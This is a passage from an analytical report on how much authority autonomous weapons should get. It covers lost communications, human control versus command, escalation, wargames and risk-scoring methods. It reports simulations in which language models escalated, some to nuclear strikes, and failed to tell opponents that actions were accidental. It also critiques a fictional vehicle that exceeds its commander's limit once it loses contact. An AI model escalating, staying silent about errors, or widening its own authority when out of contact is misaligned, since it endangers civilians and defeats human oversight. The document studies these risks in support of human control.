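In the patrol example, suppose the link fails for 30 minutes. If the drones kept attacking without a reviewer, they would on average attack 1.2 launchers and 2.5 other vehicles, and kill about five civilians. If they stopped attacking and kept watching, they would miss the chance to destroy about one launcher, though they might still be able to attack it once the link came back. Stopping is better here. Returning to base makes more sense if the drones are low on fuel or the operators suspect that someone has tampered with them.

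Letting a weapon continue after it loses contact is easier to defend where false alarms are rare and civilians are absent, as with a weapon that hunts warships in empty sea. Radio contact is difficult underwater, so requiring approval might make some weapons useless there. ARI regards lost communications as the best military argument for autonomy, but also thinks autonomous weapons are most dangerous then, because nobody can recall them.

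A limited communications link can sometimes be enough for human oversight. Scharre suggests that a crew in a nearby vehicle could approve targets over a short-range link that is hard to jam. The drone would need to send only a picture of the target and its surroundings, not continuous video. This puts the crew closer to danger, which cancels some of the benefit of using drones, but it makes it harder for the enemy to cut off human approval.

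### Control or command

"Meaningful human control" is the usual name for the standard that campaigners and many governments want autonomous weapons to meet. It has no agreed definition. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, draw on earlier reviews to list four elements that most versions share:

- Operators have the training and information to make informed decisions.
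- They have the means and the time to intervene.
- The system is well tested and behaves predictably.
- Someone is accountable for it throughout its life, from design to retirement.

Hepworth and colleagues in Australia think this standard asks for too much direct supervision. Constant intervention needs a constant communications link, which an enemy will try to cut, and it loses the speed that made autonomy attractive. They propose "meaningful human command" instead, based on how many Western armies direct their soldiers. A commander explains a mission's purpose and limits, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. Accountability comes from the chain of command and the rules of the whole unit, rather than from one operator's ability to stop the weapon.

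They illustrate the idea with a fictional robot vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to ask before taking any detour that adds more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7 percent. The vehicle can't get its message through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of this partway through and approves, because the decision served the purpose of the mission.

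This is sensible for an ambulance, since waiting could kill the patient and a slightly longer drive harms nobody. A weapon that reasoned the same way would be much more worrying. A drone that had lost its link might attack a launcher just outside the permitted area, or beside a house, because the commander's purpose was to destroy launchers, and approval afterwards could not undo the attack. Hepworth and colleagues call the vehicle's behaviour a "failsafe-mode action", but the vehicle gains authority when it loses contact, which a fail-safe system in Scharre's sense never does.

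The comparison with soldiers is also incomplete. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, a basic principle of this style of command, does not apply to machines. They rate shared understanding, the commander's intent and disciplined initiative as only partly applicable. A lieutenant who exceeds an order can explain why and be punished, but a person must answer for what a drone does, and sharing accountability across a whole unit may make it harder to establish who that person is.

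The two ideas differ less than the argument suggests. Hepworth and colleagues themselves say that meaningful control need not mean steering the machine, and a commander who sets firm limits before launch exercises a form of control. Their idea is useful for planning because it requires the commander to state the mission's purpose and the conditions under which the machine must seek human input. Devitt, who introduced the term in 2023, had a stricter version in mind, in which people would decide in advance what a system may do in each foreseeable situation. She modelled it on the instructions patients leave about their medical care in case they can no longer speak for themselves.

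The patrol would still need the reviewer even with good orders, because the software will misread 1 percent of the lorries however clearly the commander explains the mission. Orders can settle what the drones should do when a launcher enters a town or the link fails, while the reviewer checks whether the vehicle on the screen is a launcher. The commander could reasonably let the drones choose their own search routes, but the drones should not be able to relax any limit on attacks, whatever they infer about the purpose of the mission.

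## Assessing the risk of unintended escalation

Unintended escalation is a widening or intensifying of conflict that no political or military leader chose. It is harder to estimate than civilian harm because it depends on what people and machines on the other side do next. For example, a reviewer can confirm that a vehicle is a launcher without knowing how the enemy's government will respond to its destruction. The worst outcome, a war between nuclear powers, would also cause far more harm than the patrol could cause directly.

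### How a local attack can widen a war

A state hit by accident can mistake the strike for a deliberate attack. Suppose one of the patrol's drones mistakes a lorry for a launcher, and the lorry belongs to a neighbouring state that has stayed out of the war. That state's officers see a precise strike on their vehicle and may not be able to tell whether a person chose the target. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* points out that autonomous and remotely piloted systems are difficult to distinguish in practice. The army that sent the drones may itself need hours to find out what happened. If it then calls the strike a mistake, the neighbour may not believe it, just as China did not accept the American explanation that the bombing of its Belgrade embassy was a mistake.

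Automated systems can also react to each other faster than leaders can step in. Suppose two armies line a border with armed drones, and each side's software is programmed to answer any attack with 20 percent more force. One system misidentifies a flock of birds as an incoming drone and fires. If both systems follow this rule and each reply takes five seconds, the tenth reply comes after 50 seconds and is about six times as strong as the first shot (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2). If the rule were to answer with 20 percent less force, the tenth reply would be about a tenth as strong as the first shot.

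Researchers often call the first outcome a "flash war", after the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010. Automated trading helped drive US share prices down by about 9 percent that afternoon, and most of the loss reversed within minutes. A five-second automatic halt in one futures market was enough for prices there to start recovering. Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades, which is not possible with missile strikes.

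*Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, lists such interactions among the possible causes of failure in autonomous weapons. It also argues that accidents are inevitable in complex, "tightly coupled" systems, meaning those in which a change in one part directly affects another with no slack in between. Two opposing drone forces could together form such a system. Neither army could test the combined system properly, because neither has the other's software.

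Politics can make such a loop harder to stop. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a hypothetical scenario in which leaders who want to look tough during negotiations program their border drones with stricter rules. One violation then triggers a response that crosses another boundary, which triggers a further response. Any leader who tries to reverse the process looks weak at home.

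Machines may also miss signals of restraint. A commander who wants to calm a crisis might hold back a second salvo or drive launchers away from the front, hoping the other side notices. The patrol software would still class those vehicles as launchers, and the drones would attack them. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the US research institute RAND, judges that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially signals of de-escalation.

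Governments are more willing to use force when it puts fewer of their own people at risk. A government that would not risk a pilot over a disputed island might send a drone, and more missions create more chances for accidents and misread signals. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) describes this as the emerging consensus among researchers who study how conflicts start, but argues that drones can limit escalation afterwards.

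### Why a correct attack can still escalate

An attack can hit the right target, harm no civilians and still widen a war. Suppose two of the five launchers in the patrol example can carry nuclear as well as conventional missiles, and the drones can't tell which two. Destroying all five would be a tactical success, but the enemy's government might see it as the start of an attempt to destroy its nuclear forces, and feel pressure to use them before it lost them.

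*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the effect of AI on stability depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A state that is sure of this ability can safely wait when something ambiguous happens. A patrol that is very good at finding mobile launchers could weaken that confidence, so better target recognition might increase the risk of escalation.

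The same strike can be much more or less dangerous depending on who the adversary is, where it happens and when.

| | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | A militia that is already attacking with everything it has | A nuclear-armed state that fears losing its missiles |
| Place | A valley deep inside the war zone | A road 2 km from a neutral country's border |
| Moment | The sixth month of open war | The first hour of a ceasefire |

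A weapon's escalation risk depends partly on political conditions, so an official can't certify it as low in the way that a tester can measure the weapon's false-alarm rate on rural roads. Someone with current political information has to reassess the risk whenever those conditions change. The commander of a patrol may not know, for example, that negotiators are meeting that afternoon.

### RAND's wargame with thinking machines

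No war has yet shown how two large autonomous forces would interact, so much of the evidence comes from games. RAND's report describes a wargame about a future conflict in East Asia, in which China, the United States and American allies all had many autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institute, gives a step-by-step account of it:

1. The United States and Japan held a naval exercise with their ships' missile defences in fully autonomous mode. China only watched.
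2. On the advice of its AI, China sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point of this, and the blockade failed.
3. China then began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
4. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft.
5. Japan and the United States sank a Chinese submarine that had a crew. These were the first deaths.
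6. China launched a full-scale missile attack on the American and Japanese fleets, which withdrew after suffering casualties. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

RAND's summary attributes inadvertent escalation in the game to the speed of autonomous systems. In the Sasakawa account, misunderstanding seems to have mattered at least as much. The Americans could not interpret a move that a machine had proposed, and China may have thought that attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft carried little risk. Human players made the decision to sink the submarine, and it took them more than a few seconds.

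RAND concluded that escalation is less likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting at the front, because people can hesitate and losing a machine creates less pressure to retaliate than losing a person. The most dangerous arrangement is to have machines decide while people are exposed to attack. In RAND's wargame, Japan and the United States were closer to the safer arrangement and China to the dangerous one. But Japan and the United States also lost the initiative, because China could choose when to escalate.

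The players also changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve. Increasing autonomy for this purpose is like throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken, which may frighten the opponent but also removes a chance to avoid the crash.

A single game can't show how likely any of this is. The players were people imagining how future machines would behave, and a different group might have ended the crisis at the blockade. The game is better evidence that certain misunderstandings, particularly about why a machine did something, are possible than that they are common.

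### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can run many more games if language models play all the parts. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had copies of one model run eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation chose from 27 kinds of action, from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The team tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times.

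All five models escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation later. In some runs, the escalation score jumped by more than half in one day, and the researchers found no reliable way to predict when. Nuclear attacks were rare. In the scenario that began without a conflict, they made up about 0.2 percent of actions by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 chose none, but a version of GPT-4 without safety training chose them 7 percent of the time. All these models are now several generations old.

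In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the experiment with a small model that had little safety training. Reducing the randomness of its answers lowered the average escalation score by 48 percent. Asking the model to consider de-escalation before acting lowered the score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear attacks. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

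The result is encouraging, but the nations still escalated during the 14 days. The study did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so some of their restraint may have come from conceding to others. If fewer than 50 added words can more than halve a model's escalation score, other words could presumably raise it.

A small experiment at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory suggests that the goals given to AI models may affect whether they escalate. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The models avoided war in two versions of the game, but they used nuclear weapons when the analysts gave one state the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they treat the effect of goals as a hypothesis.

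*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested the effect of accidents in 21 games in which three newer models led rival nuclear powers. In 18 of the games, the simulation replaced at least one of a model's chosen actions with a more aggressive one and told only that model about the change. No model told its opponent that an action had been unintended, and opponents interpreted the accidents as deliberate aggression.

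In two of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 chose an extreme nuclear option short of all-out war, and an accident then escalated the strike to all-out war. Deadlines also seemed to increase escalation. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. But the games with deadlines had different scenarios, which may explain part of the gap.

The largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), is more useful for judging consistency. It asked eight models 9,514 multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy, five times each. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model. All five of a model's answers matched on only 43 percent of those questions, so an officer who asked once could get advice that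 the same model might contradict if asked again. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The questions have no correct answers, so the study can't establish whether any of these rates is too high.

These studies are mainly relevant to software that advises headquarters, where a person still decides. The patrol software compares images with a target profile and cannot choose between peace talks and a nuclear threat. The studies would become more relevant to weapons if an army let a language model assign drones to targets or choose how to answer an attack. Even then, testers would need to run the actual system with its actual instructions, because the results depend heavily on both.

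Payne's finding about accidents probably applies most directly to weapons, since it concerns how an opponent interprets an unexpected attack. But the opponents in his study were language models, and human governments may do better because they can call each other, consult allies and wait.

### The Petrov false alarm

Early on September 26, 1983, a Soviet officer named Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite warning system reported an American missile launch. It soon reported four more. Relations with the United States were very tense, and earlier that month a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people.

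Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radar did not confirm the launches. He later said he had been only about half sure. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

People often cite Petrov as proof that a human should stay in the loop, and part of the analogy is strong. The warning system failed in conditions its designers had not allowed for, and Petrov corrected the error using information the system did not have. His reasoning also resembles the calculation of alert precision for the patrol. A five-missile attack was so unlikely to begin with that even an alarm from a fairly reliable system would probably be false.

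Common sense would give the patrol's reviewer less reason for doubt than it gave Petrov, because a launcher on a road is plausible. Petrov faced one extraordinary alarm and had a second kind of sensor to consult, while the reviewer would see about 15 routine alerts in two hours, probably all from the same type of camera. Petrov was also assessing a warning and had no authority to launch missiles. His superiors might have rejected the alarm even if he had reported it as real.

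People also remember the case because it ended well. The crew of the Vincennes had correct data in front of them and still shot down an airliner, so human judgement can cause a disaster as well as prevent one.

Today's missile warning systems are a closer match than the patrol. In *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance*, Ariga (2026) describes how a warning of a launch over the Korean Peninsula would probably pass through automated processing, software that combines data from several sensors, and networked command systems before it reached a human decision-maker. Each layer speeds up the warning but gives an attacker another place to interfere. An officer who sees only the combined result could also find it harder to do what Petrov did, because they may no longer see when a satellite and a radar disagree.

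### How small risks accumulate

Suppose each patrol has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing unintended escalation. One way to reach such a figure is to multiply the chances of each step. At the lower false-alarm rate, the drones make about 0.5 mistaken attacks per patrol. Suppose one in 50 of these hits something that a foreign government cares about, the government considers half of those strikes deliberate, and it retaliates after a fifth of the strikes that it considers deliberate:

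0.5 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.001

Only the first number can come from testing. The others are guesses about politics, and the calculation leaves out attacks that work as intended but still cause escalation. The calculation is still useful because it shows where a safeguard could help. For example, if a hotline halved the share of mistakes that a government considers deliberate, it would halve the estimated risk.

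If patrols are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* patrols causes escalation is 1 − 0.999^*n*.

| Patrols | Chance of at least one escalation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 500 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 2,000 | 86% |

An officer approving a single patrol may reasonably consider the risk negligible, but an official who approves a programme of 500 patrols accepts a 39 percent chance of escalation. Keeping that chance below 5 percent would require a risk of about 1 in 10,000 per patrol. At the higher false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the same assumptions give a risk of about 2 percent per patrol, and escalation becomes more likely than not after 35 patrols.

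A record of patrols without escalation is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the risk is 1 in 1,000 per patrol, there is a 61 percent chance that 500 patrols will pass without escalation. By the same rule that applies to error-free trials, 500 such patrols would show only that the risk per patrol is probably below 6 in 1,000.

The risk is also unlikely to be the same every day. Suppose 450 of the patrols take place in calm periods, with a risk of 1 in 10,000 each, and 50 take place during a crisis, with a risk of 9 in 1,000 each. The total risk is still about 39 percent, but cancelling the 50 crisis patrols would reduce it to about 4 percent. However, commanders are likely to want the patrols most during a crisis.

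### Can losing a drone calm a crisis?

On June 20, 2019, when relations between the two countries were already bad, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large, expensive surveillance drone. President Trump said he called off a retaliatory strike because it might have killed 150 people, which he considered out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) likewise credits the lack of a crew with keeping the incident from starting a broader war.

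Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) describes one of Lin-Greenberg's experimental wargames, a 2017 study in which 28 people with military experience, in seven teams, planned a response to the shootdown of an aircraft. Some teams learned that the aircraft was a drone, while the three control teams learned that it was a plane with a crew of four. Lin-Greenberg found that losing a drone led to less escalation than losing a crewed aircraft, and calls this effect "remote-controlled restraint."

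Seven teams is a small sample, but because the experiment compared groups, it is better evidence about cause and effect than RAND's single game. MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* describes the broader argument in Lin-Greenberg's later book, that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder". A state can shoot down a drone to show anger without killing anyone, and the drone's owner can choose not to respond.

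However, the experiment concerned the loss of a drone, and much of the danger from an autonomous weapon comes from what it attacks. If the patrol killed a neighbouring state's soldiers, the absence of a pilot would do little to calm that state's government. In RAND's game, attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft eventually led to the sinking of a submarine with people on board, which suggests that restraint over uncrewed losses also has a limit.

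More frequent use could cancel the benefit, just as it can cancel a gain in accuracy. A remotely piloted drone has no crew to lose, and a person still chooses its targets. Lin-Greenberg's evidence is therefore a good argument for removing people from the aircraft, but it gives little support for removing them from the decision to attack. This fits RAND's finding that the risk is lowest when people make the decisions and machines are at the front.

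### Measures that reduce the risk

Leaders who want to end a conflict have to be able to recall their weapons. At the lower false-alarm rate, the patrol attacks about 2.6 vehicles an hour. If a ceasefire began halfway through the patrol and nobody could reach the drones, they would probably carry out two or three attacks after it started. A recall order needs a working radio link, so it is safer if the drones' authority to attack ends unless headquarters renews it, perhaps every ten minutes. If the link failed just after a renewal, the drones would make about 0.4 more attacks on average.

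A geographic buffer, such as a ban on attacks within 5 km of a border, makes the drones less likely to hit a neighbouring state's forces. A drone that strayed into the strip at 120 km/h would also take two and a half minutes to cross it, which gives its operators some time to react. The enemy may learn where the strip is and park launchers there, but the drones could still watch those launchers and alert a person, who would decide what to do.

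In a crisis short of war, governments can forbid autonomous weapons to fire first. If both sides obey this rule and their sensors work, no exchange begins. But a system that wrongly detects an attack will fire first despite the rule, so a person should confirm the attack before any strike in return. Ships and bases can't always wait for confirmation. Their systems could have authority to intercept an incoming missile but not to strike whoever launched it, which would prevent automatic replies from escalating. Autonomous missile defence also seems to alarm opponents less. In RAND's wargame, China did not react when American and Japanese ships made their missile defences fully autonomous.

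States can also agree on how their forces should behave when they meet. Under the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to simulate attacks on each other's ships, and their navies met regularly to discuss incidents. An agreement on uncrewed systems could set minimum distances and create a channel for quickly reporting accidental attacks, which none of Payne's models did on their own.

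It would be much harder to agree on how autonomous the weapons may be. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, though a treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. Inspectors have no comparable instrument for AI software, and an army could change the software after the inspectors left. Rules about visible behaviour, such as keeping a certain distance, are easier to check.

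Breaking Defense (2024) reports on a tabletop game that the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution ran with expert players. They concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed vessels and aircraft even if China rejected or broke them. A drone that keeps its distance is less likely to cause a collision, whatever the other drone does. Restraint can put one side at a disadvantage if it gives up a useful position, but it can also slow an exchange that neither side wants.

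Finally, autonomous weapons should have no link to decisions about launching nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, all nuclear-armed states except North Korea and Israel have said in some form that humans will control those decisions. But a leader could keep that pledge and still order a launch because of a machine's false alarm. Governments should also require people to check any automated report of a nuclear attack against an independent sensor.

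The link can be less obvious when the weapon is conventional. Before approving the patrol, the commander would have to ask whether any of the five launchers could carry nuclear missiles. If intelligence could not rule this out, political leaders should decide whether to attack them, even if the drones could identify every launcher correctly.

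## Combining the factors into a grant of authority

An official assesses the patrol's targets, information, software, tests, expected civilian harm, human oversight and escalation risk, and the seven findings support different levels of authority. Missile launchers are a suitable kind of target, for example, but two-thirds of the software's alerts are false. The official has to combine the findings into one decision about what the drones may do without human approval. The usual methods are a checklist, a weighted score, a set of minimum conditions and a risk matrix, and they can lead to different decisions.

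### Checklists

A checklist makes it less likely that someone forgets a factor. Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021), in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, compiled an unusually long one for the Center for Naval Analyses, a US research organisation. They drew 565 questions from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons, and sorted them into 13 "dimensions" of risk:

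| Subject | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Terms and responsibility | Standard terminology; continuity of legal accountability |
| Amount of autonomy | Degree of autonomy; necessity of autonomy |
| Control | Command and control; human-machine teaming; training and education |
| People at risk | Protected persons and objects; civil and natural rights |
| Evidence | Adequacy of testing; audit logs before operations; audit logs during operations |
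| Scope | Mission duration and geographic extent |

Buyers can turn each question into a contract requirement. For example, "Can operators switch the weapon off?" becomes "The system shall let operators switch it off", which testers can check. Commanders can ask the same questions before a mission.

It is especially useful to consider necessity, which means whether autonomy brings enough military advantage to justify the added risk. For the patrol, the answer differs between functions. Software can search 1,000 vehicles much faster than people can, but letting it attack on its own gains little when a drone can follow a vehicle while someone looks at it.

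None of the 13 dimensions is about escalation. A checklist also doesn't settle what to do when the answers conflict. Five bad answers out of 565 might concern unclear terminology, or they might mean nobody can recall the weapon. At a minute per question, the full list would take almost nine and a half hours, so it suits procurement better than it suits a commander planning a two-hour patrol.

### Weighted scores and minimum conditions

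Suppose officials score a system from 0 to 10 on five factors, weight them equally, and approve any system that averages above 7. The patrol gets 9 each for targets, information, testing and escalation risk, but 1 for false alarms. Its average is 7.4, so it passes, even though most of the vehicles it attacks would not be launchers. Its testing score is high because the tests reliably showed how bad the software was, so evidence against the system helps it pass.

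Averaging the scores makes the factors interchangeable. A more recent map can offset poor target recognition in the average, but it does not protect a driver whose lorry the software mistakes for a launcher. Suppliers can also raise the average by improving whichever factor is cheapest to improve.

Multiplying the five scores and taking the fifth root penalises a very low score more heavily. The patrol would then get 5.8 and fail, but raising its false-alarm score from 1 to 3 would lift the result to 7.2, and it would pass again. Scores are more useful for choosing between systems that are all acceptable.

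With minimum conditions, a system has to pass on every factor. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), by former US deputy defense secretary Robert Work, comes close to this approach. In shortened form, its seven principles are:

1. A responsible human chain of command oversees every use.
2. Only people decide to start a sequence of actions that may kill someone.
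3. People cannot transfer responsibility for using force to machines.
4. Those who authorise or operate a weapon know enough about it, the target and the surroundings to judge whether an attack is lawful.
5. Once a person starts the sequence, the weapon may finish it alone within set limits.
6. A human in or on the loop is optional if the attack follows directly from a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack.
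7. Commanders act on evidence that a weapon is misbehaving, and investigate every unintended attack on noncombatants.

The principles include no maximum error rate and no standard for how much knowledge is enough. A commander who launched the patrol without a reviewer could claim to have made a deliberate decision to attack lawful targets. The fourth principle should rule this out, but only if the commander knows the false-alarm rate and understands that the rarer launchers are, the larger the share of alarms that will be false.

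Minimum conditions can also block useful systems. Work gives the example of the CBU-105, an American weapon that releases 40 small munitions over a group of armoured vehicles. Each munition picks its own target within seconds, so requiring a person to approve every attack would take 40 operators. Work warns that such a rule could push commanders towards less precise, unguided weapons. The example supports an exception for weapons that choose targets for a few seconds, over a small area, from a group a person has already selected. It does not support one for a two-hour search among civilian traffic.

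A good system can also fail a test by chance. If it has a 90 percent chance of passing each of seven independent tests, it has only a 48 percent chance of passing them all (0.9⁷).

A third problem is that safeguards can compensate for each other. Suppose the patrol software had a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. It would fail a requirement of 0.05 percent, but with the good reviewer from the earlier calculation, about 96 percent of attacks would hit launchers. The condition should therefore apply to the share of attacks that hit launchers with both the software and the reviewer in place.

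### Risk matrices and tiers

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, recommend one for autonomous weapons. To estimate the risk, they adapt a method from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which divides it into four parts:

- Hazard is a possible source of harm, such as software that misreads lorries.
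- Exposure is what the hazard could reach, such as the 995 other vehicles.
- Vulnerability is whatever makes those people or things easier to harm. Drivers may not know that drones are overhead, or may be unable to leave.
- Response covers measures that reduce the harm, such as a reviewer or a limit on attacks.

The method also considers how one problem can cause another. Jamming could break the patrol's radio link and cut off the reviewer. Under a badly written grant, every false alert could then lead to an attack. Adding up separate scores for jamming, oversight and false alarms would miss this.

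Blanchard and colleagues use the same reasoning to question an ICRC proposal to ban weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. They argue that predictability is a matter of degree, and that a very unpredictable system might be acceptable if it could do almost no harm. For example, surprising choices of search route by a drone would be much less worrying than surprising choices of target.

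The categories in a matrix can be misleadingly broad. Suppose "unlikely" means a chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and "severe" means 10 to 1,000 deaths. Two risks in the same cell could differ 10,000-fold in expected deaths, from 0.001 to 10. A risk's category also depends on what officials count as one event. The assumed escalation risk of 1 in 1,000 is "unlikely" for one patrol, but the chance of at least one escalation over 500 patrols is 39 percent.

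Blanchard and colleagues leave the final level of tolerable risk to a forum of affected groups, and admit that it is hard to decide who should belong to a global forum. Until a forum sets that level, an official deciding whether to approve a weapon can use their work to describe the risk well, but has no limit to compare it with.

*A Risk Framework for AI-Enabled Military Systems* sorts systems into five tiers. John Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who led Project Maven, wrote it and credits the original model to R.S. Panwar, a retired Indian general.

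| Level | Kind of system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons with excessive risk | AI that replaces human judgement in launching nuclear weapons |
| 2 | High-risk weapons | A fully autonomous lethal weapon that works alone |
| 3 | Medium-risk weapons | A purely defensive autonomous weapon |
| 4 | Critical decision support | AI that helps plan attacks |
| 5 | Non-critical decision support | Personnel or finance software |

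The risk level also depends on factors such as whether the effects are reversible, whether the weapon learns during use, and how urgent the mission is. The tiers help officials decide which systems need the most scrutiny, but they do not specify what each system may do. The patrol and a drone that hunts people in a city could both be high risk, although they need very different limits. Patriot would normally be medium risk because it is defensive, yet it killed three allied airmen in 2003.

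Shanahan also thinks armies might tolerate more risk from decision-support systems than from weapons that use physical force. In *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) caution that a system that only advises people can still lead to many more civilian deaths, and that rules limited to autonomous weapons would not cover it.

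One proposal is to assess each autonomous capability, such as navigation or facial recognition, separately. A public international database would list each capability's uses, programming methods and known risks. Developers would keep a fuller record for each weapon, covering its components, how its capabilities interact, and the risks that people should watch for at every stage from design to deployment.

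This would help with the patrol, because navigation, vehicle recognition and the decision to attack need different evidence, and after an update that changed only one of these functions. But the proposal mainly organises information about risk, and does not set a rule for turning the entries into a decision about the whole weapon.

### Letting the weakest factor set the level

A workable method is to define several levels of authority, determine the highest level each factor allows, and grant the system the lowest of these. The bottom level might be not using the system at all. At successive levels above that, the system might be allowed to search and track only, to attack after a person approves, to attack unless a supervisor objects, and to attack with nobody able to intervene.

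This approach keeps the main advantage of minimum conditions, which is that good marks on other factors cannot make up for a serious failure. But a failure lowers the system's authority instead of always banning the system, so a drone that is too inaccurate to attack can still be allowed to search.

Officials have to assess the factors together before applying the rule. For the patrol, restricting attacks to the wooded corner would raise the share that hit launchers from 32 to 71 percent, and adding a good reviewer across the whole area would raise it to 69 percent. Neither measure alone reaches the 90 percent that the nine-to-one ratio requires, but together they reach 92 percent. With both, expected civilian deaths per patrol would fall from about 20 to about 1.2, of which 0.8 would be people in vehicles attacked by mistake and the rest bystanders near launchers.

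### Three systems compared

| Factor | Ship's close-in defence gun | The patrol | City drone that selects people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets and actions | Destroys incoming missiles | Destroys launchers, which can look like lorries | Attacks people, whose legal status depends on what they do |
| Information | Radar data almost as new as the event | Live video, with maps and reports that may be stale | Live video, which rarely shows who someone is |
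| False alarms | Few harmless objects fly fast and straight at a ship | 68% of alerts are false | Also 68% if one person in 200 is a fighter and the error rates match the patrol's |
| Testing | Crews can fire at realistic practice targets | A rate below 0.05% takes 6,000 error-free non-targets | Testers cannot anticipate every way that people surrender or hide |
| Civilian harm | Low in open sea, higher near ports and air routes | About 20 deaths per patrol without a reviewer | Civilians are nearby almost all the time |
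| Oversight | Too little time to approve each shot, but the crew can switch the gun off | Enough time to check every alert | Buildings block radio links, and a person may surrender after approval |
| Escalation | Low if the gun only intercepts missiles | High near a border or if launchers may carry nuclear missiles | Higher where diplomats or foreign aid workers live |
| Highest reasonable authority | Attack unless the crew objects | Search alone, and attack in the corner after approval | Search alone, with no authority to select or attack people |

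The gun could be allowed to fire automatically while a missile attack is likely. The crew should return it to manual control near friendly aircraft or a busy port, where the risk of hitting the wrong target is higher. Both sides of the debate mostly accept such guns. The two sides would be more likely to disagree if the navy added small boats to the target profile, because boats have people aboard and fishermen use them too.

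The United States once developed LOCAAS, a weapon much like the patrol, to find ballistic missile launchers that hid, fired and moved on. It could search about 160 square kilometres and destroy whatever matched its target library. CNAS reports that LOCAAS passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they considered the risk of unintended engagements too high, especially over larger areas or longer missions. A data link would have let a person check targets, but it would have added cost and a new weakness an enemy could exploit.

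A supporter of case-by-case judgement could eventually let the patrol attack on its own if the software improved greatly and the army could keep civilians out of the area. Someone who accepted the ICRC's limits might agree, since launchers are military by nature. Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules would still require a person to choose each target.

Both sides would probably refuse to grant the city drone authority today, but they would disagree about whether that decision could ever change. A supporter of case-by-case judgement would refuse because nobody has shown that software can recognise a fighter who is surrendering, and would reconsider if someone did. A supporter of a ban on targeting people would refuse whatever the test results, either because of the dignity argument or because they expect armies to widen any exception.

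If an operator gives a drone with facial recognition a photograph of one wanted man, a person has selected the target, so US policy might classify the drone as semi-autonomous. But if the software wrongly matches one stranger in 10,000, then in a district of 10,000 people it would on average match one stranger as well as the wanted man. Conn and colleagues also warn that a drone with facial recognition and good navigation could help a dictator terrorise citizens, which greater accuracy would not prevent.

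Much of the disagreement is about institutions. Case-by-case judgement works only if officials will refuse a weapon that commanders want. For a ban to work, states must be able to detect violations, which is hard when a software update could remove the need for human approval.

### Writing the grant

The grant should be short enough for the people running the mission to remember. For the patrol, it might contain:

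| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Signatory | A named commander with the authority to order the same attacks by other means |
| Targets | Missile launchers that match a stated version of the target profile |
| Actions | Search, classify and follow alone; attack only after a trained reviewer approves |
| Area | Search all 100 square kilometres; attack only in the wooded corner and outside no-strike areas |
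| Time and number | Two hours and no more than six attacks |
| Expiry | Authority to attack ends every ten minutes unless headquarters renews it |
| Automatic suspension | Lost link, stale information or more than 12 alerts in the corner |
| Suspension by a person | A suspected wrongful attack, a ceasefire or signs of enemy tampering |

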